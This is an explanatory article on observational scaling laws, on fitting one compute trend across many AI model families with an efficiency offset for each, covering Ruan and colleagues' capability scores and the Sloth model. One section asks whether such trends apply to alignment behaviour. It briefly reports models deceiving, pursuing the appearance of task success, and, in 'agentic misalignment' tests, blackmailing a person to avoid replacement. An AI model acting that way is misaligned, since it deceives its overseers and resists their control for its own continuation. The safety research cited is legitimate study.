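# Fitting one AI trend across many model families with an efficiency offset for each

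## Why trends are fitted across many developers' models

An observational scaling law is a statistical trend that relates the computation used to train AI models to their test results, estimated from models that developers have already released. Researchers collect public models, look up or measure their scores, and fit a curve, without training any models themselves. Since the models come from many organizations with different data, architectures and methods, two models trained with the same amount of computation can score very differently. Many studies therefore fit one trend for all the models and add an efficiency offset for each group of related models, which measures how far the group is above or below the shared trend at equal computation. Researchers developed this approach for capabilities, such as answering exam questions or writing code. It is less clear that it works for alignment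 behavior, meaning what a model tends to do (such as deceive, comply with a harmful request or resist an instruction) rather than what it can do.

### Scaling laws and training compute

The older kind of scaling law comes from controlled experiments. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They measured the loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next piece of text better, and found that it falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the computation used. A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%, but some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and this regularity makes extrapolation tempting.

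In practice, researchers use scaling laws to predict the performance of an expensive model from that of cheaper ones. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, require that the cheaper models share the target's training procedure and differ from it only in size and number of training tokens (words or fragments of words). Such a set is called a model family. The standard example is Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B, which Meta released together and named for their billions of parameters.

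A model family is narrower than a developer, and where one family ends is partly a matter of judgment. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) count Llama 3 and Llama 3 Instruct as two families because the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict. They count GPT-J, GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX as one. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) group models by developer instead, so all of Meta's models share one offset. Meta's recipe, meaning everything about a model's training except the amount of compute, changed from one generation to the next, so that offset is an average over different recipes.

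Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. Almost everyone estimates it with one formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting operations, as Kaplan and colleagues explain. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much, which makes four more. For Llama-2 7B the sum is 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²², the figure that Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, use. Regulators do the same arithmetic. An example in the European Commission's guidelines, which PPC Land reports, has 3.8 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion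 tokens and 7.5 × 10²² operations, and the formula reproduces it.

The compute estimate has weaknesses. Developers of closed models mostly do not publish N or D, so Mertens and colleagues used outside guesses for 16 models. They got the same qualitative picture when they repeated the analysis without those models. They also left out ten reasoning models, because the data do not capture the computation such models use while answering. Post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse some of them, barely affects the estimate. Where Mertens and colleagues knew the token counts for both stages, adding the fine-tuning tokens usually changed the total only modestly, so a chat model and its base model have almost the same estimated compute. This is tolerable in a study of exam scores but more of a problem in a study of refusals, which post-training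 is largely meant to shape.

### Why scores go through a logit

Loss has no practical ceiling to worry about, but a benchmark score cannot pass 100%, and a straight line drawn through scores eventually will. The usual remedy is to model the logit of the score,

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%, and which runs off to infinity in both directions. A straight line in the logit becomes an S-shaped curve in the score itself.

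Mertens and colleagues fitted such a line to 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, and found that ten times more compute adds 0.79 to the logit. The same step on the logit scale would raise a model at 50% to 69%, but a model at 90% only to 95%. From here on, "slope" means the change in the logit for each tenfold increase in compute.

Multiple-choice tests need one more adjustment, because a model that guesses at random gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. Some researchers, including Mertens and colleagues, rescale the scores before fitting the curve so that guessing counts as zero. Others fit a curve whose minimum is the score expected from guessing.

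According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Owen found in 2024 that a logistic (S-shaped) curve was the most accurate way to link a model's scale to its benchmark scores. But in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked at 66 tasks and found that performance plateaus with scale on some and gets worse on others. Logistic laws missed the true accuracy by 3.56 percentage points on average, while a neural network trained to extrapolate missed by 1.99. The network forecasts better, but it does not provide the slope and intercept that a study of efficiency offsets needs.

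### Too few sizes in each family

Fitting a trend within one model family keeps the recipe constant but leaves few data points. Ruan and colleagues put the typical open family at three to five sizes, which they consider too few for reliable predictions. The families in Cai and colleagues' data average fewer than two models each (285 models across 170 families). Pythia and OPT have the most sizes, with eight each.

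Llama-2 shows how imprecise a trend fitted to a single family can be. Its three sizes span a factor of ten in compute. Suppose each score differs from the family's true line by about 0.3 on the logit scale, or about seven percentage points for a score near 50%. An ordinary least-squares fit then gives a slope with a standard error of about 0.41, more than half the slope of 0.79 that Mertens and colleagues estimate. Predictions are even less certain when the line is extended to ten times the compute of the 70B model. If the line predicts a score of 50% there, one standard error either way spans 34% to 66%.

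Real families may be noisier than this. Choshen and colleagues report that changing the random seed of a training run can move the loss by up to about 4%, and that a single anomalous model can ruin the fit for a small family. Ruan and colleagues point out that when only five models cover many orders of magnitude, a steep but smooth curve can look like a sudden jump, which has confused the debate over whether some abilities "emerge" abruptly at scale.

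Meanwhile, there are thousands of public models in total. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 existing model checkpoints and 2,000 newly evaluated ones, released between 2022 and 2026. It estimated the upper edge of what models achieve at each level of compute, rather than the average trend. Public models come from hundreds of recipes, so fitting one trend to them requires deciding how much to assume those recipes have in common.

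### Three ways to combine families

Write y for a model's score, C for its training compute and f for its family. One option is a separate line for each family:

logit(y) = α_f + β_f × log₁₀ C

Fitting a separate intercept α_f and slope β_f for each family requires no assumptions about how families resemble one another, and it would be hard to improve on if each family had many model sizes. But with 170 families, it means estimating 340 parameters from 285 models. A family with one public model doesn't have enough data to determine a line. A family with two has a line that passes through both points exactly, so the fit provides no estimate of its error.

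At the other extreme is one line for everybody:

logit(y) = α + β × log₁₀ C

Owen (2024) made an early attempt to forecast benchmark scores from public models. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep et al., 2024) describes Owen's best-performing statistical models as using the same intercept and slope for every family. This requires estimating only two numbers, and the line can be applied to a new family without the data from at least one of its models that family-specific versions need.

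Pooling model families turns every difference in recipe into noise, and these differences can also bias the slope. If the developers with the best data also tend to train the largest models, the line rises partly because of the data, but a reader would attribute the whole rise to compute. Ruan and colleagues remark that Owen pooled families despite possible differences in how efficiently they use compute.

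The compromise is one slope for all, with an intercept for each family:

logit(y) = α_f + β × log₁₀ C

Here α_f represents the efficiency offset. With 170 families, there are 171 numbers to estimate. Each family's data only has to determine the height of its line, and one model can be enough for that. In the Llama-2 example, if data from hundreds of other models had already determined the slope, the range around the predicted 50% would shrink from 34–66% to about 46–54%.

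That gain is real only if Llama-2 shares the common slope, and there is evidence against assuming that it does. Choshen and colleagues compared scaling laws for loss across more than 40 families and found large differences in all the fitted parameters, including the ones that govern how quickly loss falls with size and data. They also tested borrowing, by fixing the effect of model size at values from earlier work and estimating the other parameters separately for each family. For OLMo, an open family, this predicted the loss of the 7B model from 1B checkpoints to within 1%. For OPT, extrapolating from 13B to 175B gave an error of 25%. Borrowing seems to work over short distances and to get risky over long ones, where forecasters most want help.

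A shared trend with a separate intercept for each model family predicts benchmark scores well. Cai and colleagues held out a small set of models, including Qwen-2-72B and Llama-3-70B, and tested how well several scaling laws predicted their scores on 12 benchmarks. A single line fitted to compute had an average error of 14.2 percentage points. Adding an intercept for each family cut the error to 4.8 points, while the more elaborate model the researchers proposed had an error of 7.1 at best. The intercepts did not help on the hardest tier of the MATH benchmark, where the error was 7.9 points without them and 8.2 with them.

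Maia Polo and colleagues judge earlier approaches either too restrictive, like Owen's single line for all families, or too flexible, like letting both slope and intercept vary by family. Their own law, Sloth, uses the same slopes across families and applies them to a few underlying skills. Ruan and colleagues had earlier kept slopes and intercepts specific to each family but related them all to a common scale of capability.

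### Capability and alignment behavior

All of these studies try to predict models' capabilities. People who work on safety also worry about propensities, or how a model tends to behave. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI tells providers to examine propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate, as a source of risk beyond capabilities. The law firm BCLP lists offensive cyber skill among the code's examples of capabilities and misalignment with human intent among its examples of propensities.

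The share of harmful requests a model complies with lies between 0 and 1, as an exam score does, so a straight line can be fitted to the logit of either. Exam scores should rise with compute because developers train models to get answers right, but there is no similar reason to expect the compliance rate to move in a particular direction. With deception, more compute might make a model better at deceiving or better at absorbing the training that discourages it, and the observed rate would reflect both effects.

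People already talk as though such trends exist. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak writes that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the rising stakes, and that the aim of the research is to increase the slope of the "alignment line". His graphs are fake, as the title says, and illustrate his intuitions. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* is much more pessimistic about the same generation of models. It describes them as pursuing the appearance of success at a task and treats this as a sign of serious problems.

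The measurements behind the optimistic view often come from a few releases by one developer. Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) bases much of the case for that view on Anthropic's Claude models of 2025. An AI auditor tries to provoke bad behavior, and a second model judges the result. By that measure, Sonnet 4.5, released in September, was much better aligned than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. These four models were released over six months, and any part of their training could have changed between them.

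Nobody could separate the effect of compute from the effect of recipe in a series like that, but pooling many families might make it possible. Models of different sizes within a family differ in compute but mostly share a recipe, and many families together could supply enough of these comparisons to estimate a slope. The offsets would then show how much developers differ at equal compute. Leike's essay gives a reason to expect large differences. In "agentic misalignment", a model acting on its own does something harmful, such as blackmailing a person to avoid replacement. Anthropic made some targeted training data and reward models to address this, and from Sonnet 4.5 onward the measured rate fell to essentially zero. If a fairly simple change of recipe can do that, the slope may be much less useful for forecasting alignment behavior than for forecasting exam scores.

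## One capability scale for all model families

Ruan and colleagues summarize a model's results on many standard benchmarks in one to three numbers, called capability scores. Each model family has its own slope and intercept relating compute to these scores. The families share a common scale because, for any particular test, capability scores translate into a test score in the same way for every model.

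### From a table of benchmarks to a few numbers

The method starts from a table of scores with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Ruan and colleagues filled it in for 77 base models (models before instruction tuning) from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The benchmarks cover general knowledge (MMLU), common sense (ARC-C, HellaSwag and Winogrande), school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and languages other than English (XWinograd).

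They then ran a principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces many correlated columns with a few weighted sums. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model. The second varies most among the sums that are uncorrelated with the first, and later components continue in the same way. If S_m is the list of component scores for model m, the model's score on benchmark i, measured from that benchmark's average, is approximately

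B_i,m ≈ γ_i · S_m

where γ_i holds the weights that connect benchmark i to the components. The first component accounts for nearly 80% of the variance in the table, and the first three for about 97%. The first is roughly an average of everything, the second emphasizes mathematics and code, and the third is mostly programming.

Two models in the table show why a single capability number may not be enough. Phi-1.5, a small model trained on synthetic text, scores 43.9% on MMLU, and Llama-2 7B scores 43.8% with 72 times the training compute. But Llama-2 7B scores much higher on HellaSwag (78% against 64%) and much lower on HumanEval (13% against 34%), so no single ranking of the two is right for every purpose.

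The 80% figure depends heavily on which models and benchmarks are in the table. Here, the model with the most compute used almost 50,000 times as much as the model with the least. Nearly any benchmark separates models that far apart, so nearly any two benchmarks will correlate. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. It warns that benchmarks whose models span a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations.

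The first component explains less of the variance in newer and narrower collections. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, it captures only about half the variance in a table of recent benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) split models by release date and analyzed four benchmarks within each period. The first component's share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% for models from September 2024 onward, when developers began releasing models specialized for reasoning. The fall is suggestive, but the two groups contain only eight and four models, and with four models even random scores would produce a large first component. Krakauer treats the results as provisional.

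PCA also needs a nearly complete table. Ruan and colleagues had to fill in less than 1% of their cells, whereas Krakauer found published scores for only 42% of the combinations of 39 prominent models and 14 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoid the problem by fitting whatever scores exist. Each model has one capability number S_m, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a steepness a_b:

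logit(score) = a_b × (S_m − D_b)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Two models can be placed on the same scale even if they have no benchmarks in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. The fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and no information about compute. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index is a regularly updated version of this scale that combines 41 benchmarks.

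### Two equations, one of them without a family

Ruan and colleagues connect capabilities to compute with one equation:

S_m ≈ θ_f × log C_m + ν_f

The subscript f marks parameters specific to a model family. θ_f is the rate at which each capability grows with the logarithm of compute, and ν_f sets the family's starting level. With three components, θ_f and ν_f each contain three numbers, so a family can be efficient at producing programming ability but inefficient at producing general knowledge.

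The evidence for this equation is that the first component rises almost in a straight line with log compute inside each family, with an R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) above 0.9. That is fairly impressive for the larger families, but it is weak evidence for a family of three models, because almost any three points that rise steadily will give a high R². The fit is looser for the second and third components. The line also cannot rise forever, because the first component is a weighted sum of percentages and so has a maximum. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, note that the first component saturates once its benchmarks do.

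The other equation connects capabilities to the score Y on a target test, meaning whatever the researcher wants to predict:

logit(Y_m) ≈ β · S_m + α

Here β stands for the weights on the capabilities, not a slope on compute. An extra parameter allows a minimum score above zero, though it made no difference in most of the published fits.

This equation contains no f, which is the strongest assumption in the paper. It implies that the training recipe affects performance on the target only through the capability scores, so two models with the same scores should do equally well, whoever made them and however much compute they used. For example, the equation predicts the same performance for a model trained on web text in a huge run and one that reached the same scores with much less compute on synthetic textbooks.

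In exchange, the method needs very little data for each new target. Fitting a separate line for each of 21 families would require estimating 42 numbers per target. With three components, the capability equation requires only four, or five including the minimum score, and data from every model helps estimate all of them.

Substituting the first equation into the second shows what the assumption means for compute:

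logit(Y_m) ≈ (β · θ_f) × log C_m + (β · ν_f + α)

Each family has its own slope and intercept on every target, which Cai and colleagues argue adds too many coefficients and causes poor fit. But a family's slopes and intercepts on different targets can't vary independently, because they all come from the same θ_f and ν_f. With a single capability, a family that is ahead on one test at a given amount of compute is ahead on every test that rewards that capability. If all families also had the same θ_f, they would share one slope on each target, and each family would differ only by an efficiency offset in its intercept.

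The assumption can fail if a developer trains specifically for the target test, which raises the target score without raising the other benchmarks. It can also fail if benchmark questions leak into the training data, which raises the capability scores and makes the prediction for that family too high. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not account for such contamination, or for differences in efficiency between models of the same family. The assumption is much less plausible for behaviors that developers set deliberately, such as refusing a request.

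### Measuring capability in another family's compute

A value of β · S + α is hard to interpret, so Ruan and colleagues convert it into the compute a reference family would need to match a given model. They use Llama-2 as the reference family and call the result f-equivalent FLOPs (floating-point operations, the usual unit of training compute).

The derivation takes three steps. First, compute the predicted logit of every model on the target:

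P_m = β · S_m + α

Then take only the Llama-2 models and fit a straight line through their predicted logits:

P = w × log C + b

Finally, set the line equal to the predicted logit of any other model and solve for compute, written C̄ to distinguish it from the compute the model really used:

log C̄_m = (P_m − b) / w

As an invented example, suppose there is only one capability, S, and let x = log₁₀ C − 22, so that x = 1 means 10²³ operations. In the reference family, S = x. In family A, S = 0.8x + 0.6. On one test, logit(Y) = 2S − 3 for every family.

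A model from family A with 10²³ operations has S = 1.4. Its predicted logit is −0.2, which corresponds to a score of 45%. A reference model with the same compute would score 27%. The reference family reaches a logit of −0.2 when 2x − 3 = −0.2, so x = 1.4 and the equivalent compute is 10²³·⁴, or about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. This is about 2.5 times the compute that the family A model used, so family A's compute factor is 2.5.

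With ten times more compute, family A's next model has S = 2.2 and an equivalent compute of about 1.6 × 10²⁴, so the factor shrinks to 1.6. At 10²⁵ operations the two families are level, because family A starts higher but improves more slowly. When slopes differ, a compute factor is only meaningful at a stated amount of compute.

The factor also depends on the target, because each target has its own β. Phi-1.5 is an extreme case. Applying Ruan and colleagues' published fitted coefficients to its benchmark scores gives a Llama-2-equivalent compute of about 3.0 × 10²³ for school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning and 5.4 × 10²² for two-digit multiplication. Its training compute was about 1.2 × 10²¹, so its compute factor is around 260 on the first task and 46 on the second. For Llama-2 7B, the same two formulas give 8.0 × 10²² and 7.6 × 10²², close to the true 8.4 × 10²², so rounding alone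 does not explain the gap between Phi-1.5's two factors.

These factors probably overstate Phi's efficiency. Ruan and colleagues suspect that Phi looks so efficient because the estimate leaves out the compute other models used to generate its synthetic training data. The reference line is also a weak point, because it is based on only the three Llama-2 models and the conversion extends it far beyond their range in both directions.

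### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

A curve with adjustable weights can fit existing models but fail to predict new ones, so the main tests use models left out of the fit. Ruan and colleagues fitted their equations to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama-2 7B and predicted the other 30. The largest of those, Llama-3 70B, used 75 times the cutoff compute. They computed the components from the weaker models alone to keep information from leaking into the fit.

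Some of the targets were tasks on which earlier researchers had seen sudden, "emergent" jumps, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The compute limit for the arithmetic tasks was cut to a quarter, because otherwise many of the weaker models were already close to perfect. Capability scores predicted all of these better than training compute did, often from models that performed only slightly better than chance. For one of the additional tasks, transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, the forecast had roughly the right shape but missed the actual trend, possibly because none of the eight benchmarks measures anything similar.

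They also predicted how much models gain from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. On GSM8K, the fitted slope per tenfold increase in Llama-2-equivalent compute is 1.09 without chain-of-thought and 2.04 with it. By these fits, chain-of-thought raises accuracy from 6% to 17% for a model at the level of Llama-2 7B, and from 17% to 61% for one at the level of Llama-2 70B. The same models can therefore have very different slopes depending on the prompt.

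The best-known result concerns GPT-4, which OpenAI released without disclosing its size or training data. Ruan and colleagues used instruction-tuned models to predict scores on two tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. They held out the top 10% of models on each test, which included GPT-4 and Claude-2 on AgentBench and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The predictions were accurate even though the held-out models scored more than ten percentage points above the rest, but this tests only a couple of models. When they held out 20% of the models on AgentBench instead, the forecasts were somewhat too low.

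The test also relied on GPT-4's own benchmark scores, so it was not a forecast made before GPT-4 existed. The formula for AgentBench gives its largest weights to HumanEval and MMLU, on which GPT-4 scored about 87% and 86%. The test supports the narrower claim that ordinary benchmarks contain enough information to predict performance as an agent. In July 2024 the researchers revised the paper to emphasize that the predictions start from benchmark scores, not compute. Pimpale and colleagues point out that the method cannot make predictions for a new family until someone has benchmarked a model from it.

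Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to test them on later releases. By September they had tested them on 20 new models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas accurately predicted performance on the emergent tasks. Their predictions for GSM8K without chain-of-thought were noticeably off, though still better than those of formulas based on compute. This test is better evidence than the first holdout because nobody could adjust the formulas' weights after seeing the new models.

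Pimpale and colleagues ran an independent test on 38 models, using only the first component. They repeatedly fitted earlier models and predicted later ones, leaving the target benchmark out of the component each time. The typical error was 6.8 percentage points when predicting from the capability score and 10.2 when predicting from training compute. But the 6.8-point figure requires already knowing the new model's capability score. Anyone forecasting a model before it exists has to forecast that score too, and most of the advantage then disappears. When they forecast the score from compute, the error for leading models was 10.5 points, against 11.9 for predicting the benchmark directly from compute.

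Capability scores also carry over to a rather different target, language models that developers have extended to handle images. In *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026), a single law based on principal components fitted both the Falcon3 and Llama-3.2 families with an average error of 0.0087. Using parameter count instead gave an error of 0.0383, even with a separate fit for each family. The principal-component law also fitted 32 underlying language models with an average error of 1.3%, without any adjustment for family. This directly supports leaving the family out of the second equation, at least for this kind of target.

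Extrapolating from a single family was less reliable than using the pooled data. When Ruan and colleagues extrapolated from Qwen1.5 alone and from OPT alone, each family gave an accurate prediction on one task and a poor one on another. Pooling does not require many models, though. Twelve well-chosen models from four families gave most of the accuracy of the full 47, while randomly chosen sets did much worse, even with 16 or more models.

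### Where developers still differ

If capability scores contain everything that matters, the remaining prediction errors should be unrelated to who made the model. Ho and colleagues, who use a one-number capability scale, found that the errors were related to the developer on two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on multimodal tasks.

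Epoch AI found the same kind of pattern through PCA. Models score higher on the second component if they do well on tasks carried out on a computer, and lower if they do well on vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Claude and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, hence the "Claudiness" in the title. The component is only borderline distinguishable from noise.

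Whether this counts against Ruan and colleagues depends on how many components one keeps. With one component, explaining Claude models' coding results requires a family term, which the second equation rules out. With two, the difference becomes a capability that Anthropic's recipe produces more of, which the first equation allows. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends on whether the table includes benchmarks close enough to the target to measure what is special about each recipe. In their tests, Ruan and colleagues got the most reliable predictions with three components.

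### What the capability scores measure

A measurement has construct validity if it reflects what it is supposed to measure. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Ryan Kearns argues that principal components have poor construct validity because the first component is mostly a proxy for model size and because PCA doesn't model measurement error. The effects of a badly worded question or an awkward answer format therefore end up in the capability score.

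The second criticism is mathematically correct. Psychologists usually model test results as common factors plus an error specific to each test, and PCA corresponds to that model with the specific errors set to zero. To test whether leaving out these errors matters, Kearns took 4,395 models from a public leaderboard, with scores on 19 subtasks of the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. He built an alternative in which the logarithm of model size influences several capabilities and each subtask has its own error. Then he hid one subtask at a time, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and used the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden subtask to predict the top 20%.

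The alternative had lower error than PCA on 12 of the 19 subtasks. A fair coin tossed 19 times would land heads at least 12 times in about 18% of trials. The alternative's average squared error was 1.16, against 1.47 for PCA, but this difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of the difference comes from a single subtask about ordering events in time. Allowing for measurement error is sensible in principle, but the thesis provides little evidence that it improves predictions.

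The first component accounted for at least 73% of the variance in each of these fits, and in a typical one its R² with the logarithm of parameter count was 0.53. Kearns concludes that the method's supposed capability is really scale. But Ruan and colleagues predict some correlation with scale, since compute produces capability in their first equation. An R² of 0.53 also leaves almost half the variation unexplained, and differences in efficiency between families would be part of that remainder. If the components were only a stand-in for size, they should predict no better than size does, but in the thesis's own comparison, size alone had an average squared error of 3.56, more than twice that of PCA.

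The three main factors in the alternative model are also correlated with size, with R² values between 0.38 and 0.55. Kearns credits the inclusion of size with breaking up the dominant factor, but another of his models, which uses logit-transformed scores and no information about size, also has three main factors with nearly the same shares of the variance. The logit transformation therefore seems to explain most of the breakup. A more modest criticism still matters for anyone using these scores. A first component from models of very different sizes shows that some models are generally better than others, but it is poor evidence that "reasoning" or "general intelligence" exists as a separate thing inside them.

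### Why closed models get a capability score but no offset

Compute appears in only one of the two main equations. The components come from benchmark results and are then used to predict the target, so both steps work even for a model whose developer discloses nothing. The agent tests could therefore include GPT-4 and Claude-2, which a law based on compute could not have included.

An efficiency offset, by contrast, compares capability with the compute that produced it. If we add a closed model to the invented families and its benchmarks give S = 2.2, its equivalent compute is 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, the same as for the larger model from family A. If its developer used 10²⁴ operations, the recipe is 1.6 times as efficient as the reference family's. If the developer used 5 × 10²⁴, it is only about a third as efficient. The benchmark scores and the predictions for every target are the same in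 both cases, so further testing can't reveal how much compute the developer used.

Equivalent compute is a capability score expressed in units of compute, not an estimate of the compute used to train a closed model. The two are equal only if the closed model's training recipe is exactly as efficient as Llama-2's. Calculating an efficiency offset therefore requires a separate estimate of training compute, and any error in that estimate carries over to the offset. If the estimate is three times too high, the developer will look three times less efficient than it is.

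## One slope for all, one efficiency offset for each family

When each family has its own slope, as in Ruan and colleagues' equations, the gap between two families changes with compute. A common slope makes the gap constant, so families differ only in their efficiency offsets.

Two related methods fit one slope for all families and an efficiency offset for each. In Sloth, Maia Polo and colleagues estimate each family's offset separately. Cai and colleagues, including the whole Sloth team, treat the offsets as draws from one distribution. This choice matters most for families with only one or two public models.

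### From size and data to a score

Sloth, short for "Skills Scaling Laws", assumes that a few underlying skills drive the scores on all benchmarks. For a model in family i, the level of skill k is

θ_ik = α_ik + β_k1 × log s + β_k2 × log t + β_k3 × (log s × log t)

where s is the number of parameters and t the number of training tokens. The β values are slopes, and they have no subscript i because all families share them. α_ik is the family's efficiency offset on skill k. With three skills, each family has three offsets.

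Each benchmark j then combines the skills with its own weights:

η_j = λ_j1 × θ_i1 + … + λ_jd × θ_id + b_j

The weights λ, called loadings, determine how much the benchmark depends on each of the d skills, and b_j sets how easy it is. An S-shaped curve turns η_j into a score:

score = γ_j + (1 − γ_j) / (1 + e^(−η_j))

Here γ_j is the score expected from guessing.

Sloth uses size and tokens as separate inputs because two models with the same compute can divide it differently between them. If β_k1 equals β_k2 and β_k3 is zero, the equation reduces to a law in compute alone. Maia Polo and colleagues added the product term after plotting scores on two hard benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BBH. Scores in the Pythia family, which had little training data, hardly rose with model size, while scores in the Qwen2 family, which had much more, rose steeply. The product term lets the benefit of size depend on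 the amount of data. Weak models also score close to chance on hard tests, where the S-shaped curve is flat for any family, and this could explain at least part of the pattern.

Modeling benchmarks through shared skills also needs fewer parameters. With 12 benchmarks and three skills, Sloth has 69 + 3f parameters for f families. Fitting each benchmark separately to compute, with one slope shared by all families and an intercept for each family, takes 36 + 12f. For 53 families, Sloth has 228 parameters and the separate fits have 672.

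### An efficiency measure from economics

The skill equation comes from stochastic frontier analysis, a branch of economics that measures how efficiently producers turn inputs into output. Two farms with the same land and labor can have different harvests, and economists want to know how much of the difference is efficiency and how much is weather. The usual model is

log output = f(log inputs) + v − u

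The function f describes the frontier, the most that any producer could be expected to get from those inputs. The term v is luck, good or bad. The term u is inefficiency, which is never negative because no producer can be more efficient than one on the frontier.

In Sloth, parameters and tokens are the inputs, a skill is the output, and the offset α measures the family's efficiency. The formula for the skill is a simplified version of the "translog" production function from economics. It includes the logarithms of the inputs and the product of those logarithms, but not their squares.

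Sloth also leaves out the frontier itself. Its offsets can be positive or negative, and their zero point depends on the average model in the dataset, so they show how a family compares with other families, not how far it falls short of the best possible recipe. The skill equation has no separate term for luck either. Its α includes everything that a family's models share apart from size and tokens, such as data quality and post-training.

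### Placing a family from a single model

If many other families have already determined the slopes, loadings and b values, a new family adds only its offsets as unknowns, and its first model has a score on every benchmark.

In an invented example with one skill, a benchmark has η = 2θ − 3 and gives no credit for guessing. The new family's small model scores 45%, which is a logit of −0.2, so θ is 1.4. If the shared slopes predict a contribution of 1.0 from the model's size and tokens, the remaining 0.4 is the offset. If they predict a contribution of 1.8 for the family's planned large model, adding the same 0.4 gives θ = 2.2, a logit of 1.4 and a predicted score of 80%. Without the offset, the predicted score would be 65%.

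A second benchmark would give a slightly different estimate of the offset, and the fitted value would fall between the two. With three skills, a model needs scores on at least three benchmarks whose loadings differ enough. Most models on the leaderboards have six or more scores, so this requirement is usually easy to meet.

All those scores come from the same model, which is the estimate's weak point. If that model's training run went unusually badly, every benchmark would understate the family's efficiency, and the agreement among them would make the estimate look more reliable than it is. Scores from a second model in the family would provide a check that running more benchmarks on the first model can't.

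### Fitting the equations

Maia Polo and colleagues estimate all the parameters together by minimizing the errors in predicted scores. They use the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones in proportion to their size. They set the threshold between small and large at one percentage point, so most errors count in proportion and a few unusual scores can't dominate the fit. Because the problem can have several local solutions, it is worth starting from several random points. The fit takes seconds on a laptop.

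The basic version uses the fixed S-shaped curve above. The other uses a small neural network to learn a separate rising curve for each benchmark. A learned curve can fit a benchmark whose scores level off early, but it may be wrong for models unlike those in the data.

Different sets of skills, with different offsets, can give exactly the same predictions, because one can mix the skills together and adjust the loadings to compensate. Maia Polo and colleagues prove that this is the only ambiguity in the basic version, given some standard conditions, and choose the mixture that makes the loadings easiest to interpret. They also chose the names of the resulting skills. "Reasoning" has high loadings for mathematics, science and logic benchmarks, "knowledge" for ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande, and "instruction following" for IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions. The interpretation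 of instruction following no longer holds when the model has four skills instead of three. A claim that one family is more efficient at "reasoning" than another depends on how the skills are mixed and named, although a forecast of a benchmark score doesn't.

### Predicting a family's larger models

The main test imitates a developer who has trained one small model and wants to predict how a larger one will perform. The data cover 30 families, or 53 if base and instruction-tuned models count as separate families, and 12 benchmarks from the two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Only 15 of the 30 families appear on both versions. For each test family, Maia Polo and colleagues included only its smallest model in the fit and predicted the others. When they tested a base family, they also removed its instruction-tuned counterpart, and vice versa, so that the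 counterpart's scores couldn't inform the predictions.

The baselines for Sloth included Owen's single line for all families, a compute-only line with a common slope and family intercepts, and a version of Ruan and colleagues' method that predicts principal components from compute. Another baseline used size, tokens and family intercepts but fitted each benchmark directly instead of through shared skills. Sloth often had the lowest average error, and it was about as accurate as this baseline or better. The principal-component method often fitted curves that were too flat and underestimated the performance of larger models.

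For Yi-1.5, a model family from the Chinese company 01.AI, most of the gain came from the offset alone. On the first leaderboard's six benchmarks, the single line missed by 11.0 percentage points on average. Giving each family its own intercept cut the error to 2.3 points, with compute still the only input. Sloth with three skills and learned curves reduced it to 1.7.

In a second test, the two smallest models of each family were available for fitting, which is enough to give each family its own slope as well. For Yi-1.5, a compute line with its own slope and intercept missed by 6.5 points, while Sloth with two skills and learned curves missed by 2.1. A slope fitted to two models carries all of their noise into the extrapolation. This is only one family, but it is the kind of case where a shared slope makes sense.

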